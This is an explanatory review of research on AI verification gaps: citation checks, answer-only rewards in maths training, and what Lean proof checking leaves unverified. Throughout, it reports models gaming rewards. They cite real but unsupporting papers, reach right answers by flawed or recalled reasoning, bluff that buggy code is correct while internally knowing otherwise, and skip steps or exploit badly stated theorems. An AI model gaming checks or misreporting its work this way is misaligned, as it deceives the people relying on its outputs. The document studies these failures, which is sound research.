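Comparisons between models from the same provider suggest that one quality can improve without the other getting worse. GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini on both. Perplexity's reasoning model distorted its sources in 18 per cent of citations, compared with 34 per cent for the standard model, while the share of unsuitable sources was nearly the same for both.

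### Does checking existence make support worse?

None of these audits shows that anyone's checking caused the gap between how often cited sources exist and how often they support the claims they are cited for. The gap may only reflect that it is harder to supply a source that supports a claim than one that exists.

Comparing models gives little sign of relocation. If models got better links at the expense of support, those with the most working links should tend to have the least support. Among the 11 leading models that Onweller and colleagues tested, the correlation between working links and support is weakly positive (about 0.26). From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, links and relevance improved while support fell by 11 points, which is consistent with relocation. But from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, all three scores fell. The developers also changed much else between versions, and how they reward citations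 isn't public.

In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four AI systems write academic-style documents under stricter or looser citation requirements, then looked up the references in scholarly databases. The systems produced more invalid or inconsistent references under stricter requirements. Without such requirements, they more often made unsupported claims instead.

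The demand for citations seems to have moved the problem from the claims to the references. But the study had only 36 documents, or nine per system if they were evenly divided, and it reports only an association. It also tested a demand for references rather than a check on them, since the systems faced no consequences during writing if their references were false. A system can meet such a demand with anything that looks like a source, so invented references are a predictable result.

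The closest thing to a direct test is a student project at Stanford. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained a small Llama model to cite papers that exist. The model had no search engine and had to recall references from memory. A program looked each one up in scholarly databases, and the reward for an answer was:

R = (real references − 2 × invented references) / all references − a small penalty for uncited sentences

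An answer with no references scored −1. On a separate set of 40 medical questions, the model invented 85.5 per cent of its references before training and 76.7 per cent at the best point in training. The number of real references rose from 168 to 287 across 160 answers, while the total number per answer hardly changed.

The model could easily have gamed the reward by citing nothing, which scored −1. That was higher than its average answer, which scored −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best. The model didn't learn to leave out citations, perhaps because it seldom or never tried.

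The model did change in ways that the reward didn't intend. The share of references with a DOI, a permanent identifier that links to a paper, fell from 54 to 14 per cent. Goyal considers this more careful behaviour, because the model had often invented DOIs. But leaving out DOIs may by itself account for part of the measured improvement, since the program could reject a real paper with a wrong DOI and accept the same paper without one. Readers also lose a convenient link to genuine references.

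On some questions, the model cited more famous papers after training. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the original model cited a study on that subject. The trained model cited better-known work on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. This example is consistent with errors shifting from citing nonexistent papers to citing irrelevant ones, but Goyal picked it because the reward fell most on that question. The project didn't measure relevance across all the questions, or whether any of the papers supported the claims.

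Search tools for researchers can rule out invented references more directly. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a typical design. The tool retrieves real papers and labels them, the model writes an answer using the labels, and ordinary code checks that every label in the answer matches a retrieved paper. If one doesn't, the model must rewrite the answer. Tay looked up 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found none that were invented.

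With this design, the model can't pass the check by inventing a paper, but it can still cite a real one for the wrong claim. It is unknown whether the check makes this more common. The model now has relevant papers to cite, which should make accurate citation easier. But the code accepts any of those papers for any sentence, so the check doesn't favor the right one.

### arXiv's penalty for invented references

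Invented references have become common enough for publishers and repositories to act. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated 146,932 invented ones in 2025 alone.

In May 2026 arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, clarified its penalty for unchecked AI output. An author whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" of it can't submit anything for a year. After that, according to 404 Media, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will. Such evidence includes invented references and leftover comments from the model, such as a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers and that readers can complain about any it misses.

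Authors are responsible for much more than they can be banned for. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, holds them responsible for errors, incorrect references and misleading content of every kind (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). But a real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it is rarely the incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI output that a ban requires, because a person who read the paper carelessly, or read only its abstract, could have made the same mistake.

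The high threshold protects honest authors, but it also makes the check easy to pass. Tay names about ten tools that compare a reference list with scholarly databases. An author can use one to remove the invented references without opening any of the remaining papers.

Checking only that references exist could weaken the reasoning behind the ban. Dietterich argues that if the authors didn't check the model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". An invented reference is good evidence that they didn't check, as long as careless authors leave such references in. Once careless authors routinely run a checker before submitting, a clean reference list will be weaker evidence that authors read their sources.

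Enforcement is also difficult, as the title of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* suggests. In October, arXiv also changed its submission rate limits as a stopgap. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, leading to almost 9,000 support tickets. With that workload, moderators could at most compare citations with their sources for a random sample of papers.

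### The missing measurement

No study has yet compared how often sources support the claims that cite them before and after an existence check is introduced. Goyal had answers from the same model before and after training, so measuring this would only have required someone to read the cited papers. Researchers could also compare arXiv papers from before and after May 2026, though authors switched to newer models over the same period.

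The result of such a study would depend on whether the researchers counted all citations or only the real ones. Suppose that 60 of every 100 citations a model gives are real, and 45 of those support their claims. After the developer adds an existence check, all 100 are real and 55 support their claims. The share of real citations that support their claims has fallen from 75 to 55 per cent, which looks like relocation, but the share of all citations that do so has risen from 45 to 55 per cent, which looks like spillover.

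Readers now get ten more supported citations per hundred and no longer waste time looking for papers that don't exist. But the number of real papers cited for claims they don't support has risen from 15 to 45, and readers can find those only by opening the papers.

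## What happens to the reasoning when only the final answer is checked?

An answer key makes mathematics easy to verify, since a program only has to compare the model's final answer with the key. Nobody reads the derivation, just as nobody reads the cited page when a citation check only confirms that the link works.

When only the final answer is checked, striking out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 earns the same reward as dividing top and bottom by 16. Striking out the shared digit also gives the right answer for 26/65, which becomes 2/5, but the wrong one for 13/34, which becomes 1/4. Training would discourage this method only if the problems included enough fractions like 13/34.

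Mang and colleagues give a subtler example. One round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up two units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. A model trained on final answers mistook each of the three moves for a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still right, because two rounds return any point to where it began, so undoing two gives the same result as undoing six.

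An outcome reward gives every step in a solution the same credit, whether the step is right or wrong. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by a small Qwen model. In the solutions with right answers, 18.2 per cent of the steps were wrong but would have earned the same reward as the correct steps. In those with wrong answers, 49.9 per cent of the steps were correct but would have received the same penalty as the mistakes.

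*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier mistakes, counts accepting a right answer with flawed steps as a verifier error only if the developer meant to reward valid reasoning.

A model can reach a right answer through a bad reasoning step, but a bad step can also lead to a wrong answer on the next question. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) had small models answer questions about news articles. One model's answers were faithful to the article 67 per cent of the time, but its reasoning was free of unsupported sentences only 6 per cent of the time. That figure rose to 39 per cent when only the steps that mattered to the answer were counted.

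Nie and colleagues then took cases where the model had given a right answer despite an unsupported step, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on that step. The model gave unfaithful answers to 59 per cent of them. Nie and colleagues kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time, so the 59 per cent figure is closer to a worst case than an average.

### Six kinds of flawed solution

Mang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Four annotators then read its solutions to competition problems and sorted the flaws they found in solutions with correct answers into six types.

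| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero, when it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Striking out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the right answer after confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one happens to be | 18 |
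| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these reasoning errors are worse than others. A teacher might take off one mark for a missing check that x isn't zero, but would give little credit for a miracle step, where the solution jumps to the right answer without a valid derivation.

Flawed ways of reaching a correct answer also differ in how much training can reinforce them. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a model can learn to exploit a systematic error but not a random one. In another of Mang and colleagues' examples, a model calculates a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 either way. Such a coincidence will rarely recur, whereas recalling an answer works on every problem whose answer the model has seen.

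Mang and colleagues tested whether recall explains the miracle steps by making the model answer without any reasoning and collecting its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83 per cent of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63 per cent of those whose solutions had other flaws. So the model often had some access to the answer before it wrote a derivation, especially when the derivation contained a miracle step.

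Sixty-four guesses is a lot, though. For one problem with the answer 809, the guesses included 807, 808 and 810, which looks as much like estimation as memory. If the probe used the solutions in the table, which contain only 21 miracle steps, the 20-point difference could also depend on a few problems. Mang and colleagues consider memorisation a likely contributor but call the evidence correlational.

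They also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions chosen to be hard. The small model had answered each question correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. Human annotators found flaws in the reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers (14 per cent), 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 (30 per cent), 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 (42 per cent) and 12 of o4-mini's 25 (48 per cent).

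These rates are weak evidence about ordinary questions, or about the much stronger models that have since replaced these four. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, because the model often left out steps, which made its reasoning hard to judge.

One of the questions is how many pairs of positive numbers a and b satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The only pair is a = 1/2 and b = 1, and the hard part is showing that there are no others. Claude Sonnet 4 found the pair by trial, tried some alternatives that failed, and declared it the only one. GPT-5 made a smaller mistake, overlooking the possibility of a zero denominator while simplifying. Both solutions counted as flawed.

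### Why rewarding answers might still improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues derive their claim that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning from a short calculation. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. With a large enough group of attempts, the average push that training gives to sound attempts is

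(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

and the average push on unsound attempts is

−p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Whenever α is greater than β, training makes sound reasoning more likely on average.

But β is an average over every kind of unsound reasoning, and some kinds may work very well. Suppose a model answers in three ways (the figures are illustrative):

| Way of answering | Share of attempts | Right answers | Average push |
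|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 40% | 90% | +0.69 |
| Recalled answer with invented steps | 10% | 95% | +0.79 |
| Muddled reasoning | 50% | 20% | −0.71 |

The theorem holds here because training discourages unsound attempts as a group, with a push of −0.46. Yet training favours recall more strongly than sound derivation. At first this matters little, because both become more common as muddled reasoning declines. Once the muddled attempts are gone, leaving perhaps 80 per cent sound derivations and 20 per cent recalled answers, the average reward is 0.91. Sound derivations succeed 90 per cent of the time, slightly below that average, so training begins to discourage them.

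An outcome reward could therefore improve reasoning early in training and harm it later. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail when a flawed habit happens to produce right answers, in which case training may reinforce the habit. The example shows that a successful shortcut can spread even when the assumption holds.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar competition between honest work and a shortcut. They asked small models whether a Python function was correct. A model that answered "buggy" earned a reward r only if it also gave an input on which the function failed. A model that answered "correct" earned a reward b without any check, so calling a buggy function "correct" was a bluff that always earned b.

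Suppose a valid counterexample earns a reward of r, a bluff earns b, and a model's counterexamples work with probability p. An honest attempt on a buggy function then earns pr on average, so the simplest prediction is that the model stays honest when pr is greater than b. One coding model started with a p of 0.735. If r is 1, that model should stay honest when b is 0.7, but its honesty is at risk when b is 0.8.

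This prediction held up well on code, on logic puzzles and on maths problems where the model could earn a reward for saying "I don't know". No run with pr above b ended in near-total bluffing. Some runs with pr just below b also recovered, because the model got better at honest attempts before bluffing replaced them. When Bottman and Oblomkov instead rewarded honest attempts at random, at the same average rate, getting better at them earned nothing extra, and every run with pr below b ended in near-total bluffing.

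This suggests rewarding honest work highly until the model is good at it. On the harder logic puzzles, models that started with a high reward stayed at least 67 per cent honest after it was cut. Models that trained at the lower reward from the start were at most 47 per cent honest after 160 training steps. The reward for finding bugs can also be too large. When honest attempts earned three times the reward of bluffs on average, both coding models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

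On the easier logic puzzles, the bluffing models still represented the right verdict internally. A simple detector that Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still read that verdict after the model had stopped giving it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that outcome rewards change a model's outputs rather than its internal representation of errors in arithmetic. If so, what a model writes after such training may be a poor guide to what it could have worked out.

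### Where the studies conflict

Concern about the reasoning behind right answers is older than these studies, but Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 work on prover-verifier games dealt with legibility. Legibility differs from soundness because a solution can be easy to read and still contain an obvious mistake.

Wen and colleagues tested the soundness of the reasoning by comparing Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained in a process where only its final answers were checked. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. Earlier work had found that models without this training catch up on Pass@K when K is large, which suggested that the training only helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

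Wen and colleagues' alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if another model also judges its reasoning correct and complete. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, the untrained model no longer caught up with the trained one, even with 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is especially useful because that contest took place after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

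The benefit was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and there was none on a set with many physics questions. A measure that requires only one success in 1,024 attempts is also sensitive to errors by the judge. If a problem has 100 flawed solutions with right answers, and the judge has a 3 per cent chance of passing each one, at least one will pass 95 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by judging each solution several times, and the trained model still scored well when every verdict had to be favourable.

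Yu and colleagues measured something different, so their results only appear to show the opposite. To see whether a model uses its reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and made the model answer immediately. If the final answer is already as likely near the beginning as at the end, the rest of the reasoning made no difference. To see whether the reasoning is sufficient, they removed the answer from it and asked another model to work out the answer, once with the original question and once without. If the two answers match, the reasoning counts as sufficient.

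When a small Qwen model was trained with only its final answers checked, its use of its reasoning fell on 19 of 40 tasks, and the sufficiency of that reasoning fell on 17. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on number puzzles ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

Many of these tasks don't seem to need written reasoning. Yu and colleagues found that where use and sufficiency both ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. On hard competition maths, use rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11 to 56 per cent. Wen and colleagues found their clearest improvement on this kind of problem.

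Yu and colleagues' two measures don't test validity either. An invalid step, such as striking out the sixes in 16/64, could score well on both, since the model uses it to get 1/4 and a reader can follow it to the same answer.

Wen and colleagues' findings conflict with those of Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *FAPO*. Both teams used problems from the same collection and tracked, during training, the share of a model's right answers that had sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues found that this share rose slowly but steadily from the first steps, and that many right answers still had flawed reasoning late in training. Ding and colleagues found that the share with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30 per cent throughout, even as accuracy improved.

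Sound reasoning can become more common even when the share of right answers reached through flawed reasoning stays constant. If a model's right answers rise from 30 to 60 per hundred attempts and 30 per cent of them still rest on flawed reasoning, the number with sound reasoning rises from 21 to 42 and the number with flawed reasoning from 9 to 18. Ding and colleagues' result therefore fits the claim that outcome rewards produce more sound reasoning, but it contradicts the idea that they gradually eliminate unsound reasoning.

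The two teams used different models and judges, which may explain the difference, but the mix of problems may matter too. As a model improves, it starts to get right answers on harder problems, where flawed reasoning is more common. The overall share of right answers with flawed reasoning can therefore stay constant even if the reasoning improves on each problem. Wen and colleagues averaged the share problem by problem and separated easy problems from hard ones.

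Model size is another possible explanation. The constant 30 per cent came from a model with 7 billion parameters. Ding and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B, the model that Wen and colleagues started from. After outcome-only training, their judge found flawed reasoning in 15.5 per cent of its right answers on AIME 2024 and 10.9 per cent on AIME 2025. These shares are lower, but without the share before training, we can't tell whether it fell.

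On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the same model's reasoning was flawed in 45.7 per cent of its correct answers. That fits Wen and colleagues' formula, because guessing among a few options often succeeds, which narrows the gap between α and β.

### What changed when the steps were checked

Mang and colleagues also trained the same small model with a reward for its reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem, with criteria aimed at the six flaws, and a small judge model scored each solution against it. The other training settings stayed the same. The study's main results were:

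| Measure | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024: a right answer in 1,024 attempts | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| AIME 2024: a sound solution in 1,024 attempts | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |
| Human review: right answers with sound reasoning | 251 | 304 |
| Human review: right answers with flawed reasoning | 152 | 153 |

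Checking the reasoning helped the model find more right answers and more sound solutions. Miracle steps, where the model jumps to a correct answer without a valid derivation, fell by 71 per cent. But on 21.3 per cent of the AIME problems, the model reached the right answer at least once but never with reasoning that the judge accepted. When only the final answer was rewarded, the figure was 31.2 per cent.

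Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this to the longer solutions that the rubric encouraged, which leave more room for slips. In the reflection problem, for example, the rubric-trained model correctly worked out that two rounds return any point to its starting place, and so six do as well. Then, while double-checking its answer, it wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3).

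This is hardly relocation, since such a slip doesn't help a solution get approved. The extra length could still be a form of gaming if the judge gave higher scores to longer solutions. Mang and colleagues reject this explanation because longer solutions were less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24). But the correlation doesn't rule out gaming, because padding could raise a solution's score whether or not the solution is sound, and harder problems call for longer solutions anyway.

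The tally behind the 71 per cent fall in miracle steps excludes flawed solutions that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score. Mang and colleagues left these out because a rubric can't correct flaws that it fails to detect. But a model that had learned to fool the rubric would produce such solutions. In a separate test of the judge model used in training, 17.6 per cent of the solutions with full marks were flawed.

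The improvement was smaller in the human review, which covered four attempts per problem from each model. The rubric-trained model produced about a fifth more sound solutions, but just as many flawed solutions with right answers, so the flawed share of right answers fell only from 38 to 33 per cent. There is therefore good evidence that the check increased sound reasoning, but much weaker evidence that it reduced unsound reasoning.

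Ding and colleagues kept the answer check and added a penalty for flawed reasoning. A right answer with sound reasoning scores 1, a right answer with flawed reasoning scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1. Training compares each attempt with the group average, so the effect of a 0 changes as the model improves. If eight attempts include one sound solution, two flawed ones and five wrong answers, the average is −0.5, and training encourages the flawed solutions because they score above it. If four are sound, two flawed and two wrong, the average is 0.25, and training discourages the flawed solutions.

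This lets the model use shortcuts while it can do little else. In a preliminary experiment, Ding and colleagues scored flawed solutions as low as wrong answers from the start. The model ended up performing better than it did with the outcome reward alone, but it improved more slowly at first.

With the milder penalty, the share of the larger model's right answers that had flawed solutions fell from 15.5 to 7.1 per cent on AIME 2024, and from 10.9 to 1.7 per cent on AIME 2025. Accuracy rose by about 4 points on each. On the multiple-choice science test, the flawed share fell only from 45.7 to 42.0 per cent.

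Qwen3-32B, which judged these solutions, had also labelled the training data for the experiment's judge. Both the check and the evaluation would therefore have missed any kind of flaw that Qwen3-32B can't recognise. Human readers found a similar pattern, but they examined only 20 right answers from each model on each test. The number with flaws fell from 4 to 2 on AIME 2024, from 1 to 0 on AIME 2025 and from 10 to 7 on the science test.

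Yu and colleagues found that adding a reward for either the use or the sufficiency of reasoning generally improved the other as well, while accuracy stayed about the same. They worried that a model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so they measured sufficiency again after removing such restatements and found that the improvement remained.

Checks on individual steps have been easier to game. Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of steps that were correct before the first error. The model learned to write down only the steps it was most confident about and skip the others, so the reward encouraged jumps in reasoning that it should have prevented.

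Nie and colleagues rewarded a model for each sentence that was faithful to the source text. The model could earn this reward with such sentences even if they contributed nothing to the answer, so they added a penalty for uninformative steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that a very small model rewarded only for its steps often contradicted itself, because each step could look plausible even when the steps didn't fit together.

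These judges were models, which can miss a gap in the reasoning or accept an empty step. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded right answers to formal logic problems together with proofs that the program Lean had checked. Average results on three models were 1.8 to 6.4 per cent better than with the best alternative method.

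## What is left unchecked when a computer verifies a proof?

Lean, the program that checked the logic proofs for Chen and colleagues, accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. This makes it about the strongest check on reasoning available. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. AI has made it much easier to use. Taylor links to instructions that let any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model formalise a paper (translate it into Lean).

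### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. Each step of a proof has to apply one of a fixed set of logical rules to definitions, axioms or theorems that Lean has already accepted. Many of these theorems come from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.

Suppose a model has to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n² for every n. In ordinary prose, it could test n = 1, 2 and 3 and declare the rule proved. Annotators found this flaw, among others, in maths solutions with right answers. Lean would reject the argument because three cases don't prove the rule for every n. The model could instead use induction, showing that the rule holds for n = 0, where the sum is 0, and that whenever it holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1. The second step follows because the next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². Lean would accept this proof.

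Models usually write short commands, such as one that simplifies an expression, and Lean expands them into a long chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks the whole chain. Nobody has to trust the model or the commands, because the kernel rejects any invalid step.

An author can still deliberately leave part of a proof out, either by using the Lean keyword "sorry" in its place or by adding an unproved claim as an axiom. A reader therefore has to confirm that the finished theorem relies on neither. Other people must also be able to run the check, so the Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* recommends publishing the code as a project that specifies the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib.

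The kernel itself can contain bugs, and accepting a false proof because of one would be a verifier error. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a difficult proof. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to.

Lean's developers responded by letting authors recheck a proof with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, and proved that it can never accept a contradiction if the set theory behind the proof is consistent. This guarantee still depends on the official kernel, which checked the proof, and on the compiler, which could have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, whose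 compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so the extra checking adds little time.

When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians used con-leche to recheck it. Because there are now several independent checkers, the kernel is the least likely place for a mistake.

### A true theorem with the wrong meaning

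Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. However reliable its kernel is, Lean doesn't check that the formal statement matches the author's plain-language description of it.

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that customers can't overdraw their accounts, and writes this theorem:

For all natural numbers p (paid in) and w (withdrawn), p − w ≥ 0.

The natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. A function in Lean must return a value of the right type for every input, so subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number, and Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. The theorem that p − w is never negative is therefore true for every p and w. It holds even when a customer pays in 3 and withdraws 5, which is 2 too many, because p − w is then 0. With integers, 3 − 5 would be −2, so the theorem would be false and no proof of it would pass. The programmer should have proved that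 the software never lets w exceed p.

Division by zero gives 0 in Lean. Suppose a company defines a program's failure rate as failed tests divided by tests run, and proves that the rate is at most 1 per cent. If nobody ran any tests, the rate is 0/0, which is 0, so the program meets the 1 per cent limit.

These conventions don't make Lean contradictory. The theorem that (a/b) × b = a, for example, requires b to be nonzero. But a reader who assumes the everyday meaning of the symbols can misunderstand a correct theorem.

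A theorem can also have hypotheses that can't all be true at once. Suppose a function f on the real numbers satisfies f(x + 1) = f(x) + 1 for every x and never exceeds 100. Lean would accept a proof that f is continuous, and it would also accept a proof that f is discontinuous, because no such function exists. Each time x increases by 1, so does f(x), so f must eventually exceed 100. The contradiction is easy to see here, but in a research paper it could be hard to spot among a dozen technical conditions.

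One remedy is to require a formal example that satisfies all the hypotheses, since an empty theorem has none. An honest author usually has an example in mind, so the requirement adds little work. It won't always be practical, because whether an example exists is sometimes an open problem. It also wouldn't have helped with the bank account, where many examples exist.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is wrong in a different way. In this version, no natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed code and would reject any proof of it.

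This mistake can't lead a reader to accept a bad proof of the theorem, because the statement as written is false and can't be proved. But if the task were to prove or disprove the statement, a model could submit the three zeros as a counterexample, and Lean would accept the proof even though it doesn't refute Fermat's Last Theorem. Training on badly stated problems could reinforce the search for such loopholes.

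It therefore matters who writes the statement. If a competent person writes it in advance, the model can hardly pass the check without a real proof. But a model that writes both the statement and the proof can also pass by proving something easier than what the author describes.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, along with a construction that the other two depended on.

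None of the three had Lean code, although about 45 per cent of the manuscripts did, according to Xena. OpenAI had warned readers about the manuscripts without Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's notice that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

The withdrawals alone are weak evidence that Lean made a difference. All three came from one error, and a single error placed at random would have landed in a manuscript without Lean code about 55 per cent of the time. A better argument is that Lean's kernel rejects a proof step with the wrong sign. But a wrong sign in the statement or in a definition could go undetected if the resulting theorem was still true.

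A paper's Lean code may also not cover its main result. Xena counts around 38 of the 290 theorems with code (13 per cent) where the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Readers have to check the rest of the argument themselves.

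OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, so this isn't faking. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some of the translations were unfinished. But readers can easily be misled, because *OpenAI Math Collection* puts a "Lean" badge on each family of papers that has some Lean code. The badge doesn't show that the code matches the papers' claims, just as a working link in a citation doesn't show that the source supports the claim.

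Somebody also has to run the code, which can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until it compiled on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Many of OpenAI's papers had not been through all the recommended tests by mid-November, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

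### Statements too long to read

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line, so a mathematician who knows Lean can check its meaning in a minute. Other statements need long definitions first. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists every finite simple group, including 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no regular family. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, and a person has to read them to confirm that it is the right theorem. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions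 of the sporadic groups.

He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. It is good evidence against one kind of mistake in the definitions. If the definition of one sporadic group described a different group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But the proof is no evidence against a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list fitted every group, the theorem would be true for a trivial reason.

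Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is a collection of research that AI has formalised. Lean's kernel has checked the proofs, and none of them uses "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. But Google DeepMind cautions that people still need to verify that the formal statements match the papers.

### Software that provably doesn't crash

A proof about software can cover far more cases than tests can. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the kind of work that used to take experts years.

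The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding programs large numbers of random or malformed inputs. Each fuzz test enters a library at a particular point. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits of what Claude proved:

| | Within the proofs | Outside them |
|---|---|---|
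| Inputs | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Code | What runs from 239 entry points | Code that these tests never reach |
| Machine | A model of a RISC-V processor and Linux | Other processors, and anything the model gets wrong |
| Behaviour | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion | Whether the output is right |

The guarantee in the first row is remarkable because fuzzing could never try every input. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. Trying to prove the property also exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, as expected, since a proof can't succeed while a crash is possible.

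The last row gives the most important limit. An image library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle could still satisfy the theorem. Ordinary test suites compare outputs with the right ones but, unlike the theorem, cover only a few inputs. A developer who replaced the tests with these proofs would gain protection against crashes but lose most of the evidence that the software produces the right output.

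The same limit applies to the patches Claude made for some of the bugs before completing the proofs. A patch can prevent a crash by handling an unusual file correctly or by refusing to open it, and a proof that the program doesn't crash can hold in either case.

### Proofs that nobody learns from

A computer-checked proof may not explain why a theorem is true, even if the formal statement matches what its author intended. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. At 50 lines a page, it would fill 260,000 pages, compared with 129 for Andrew Wiles's original proof. Wiles's proof is shorter partly because he could cite earlier work that Claude had to formalise. Still, a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true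 would do better to read Wiles.

Proof checkers do not test whether a proof explains its result, whether the result is interesting, or whether anyone understands it. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark.

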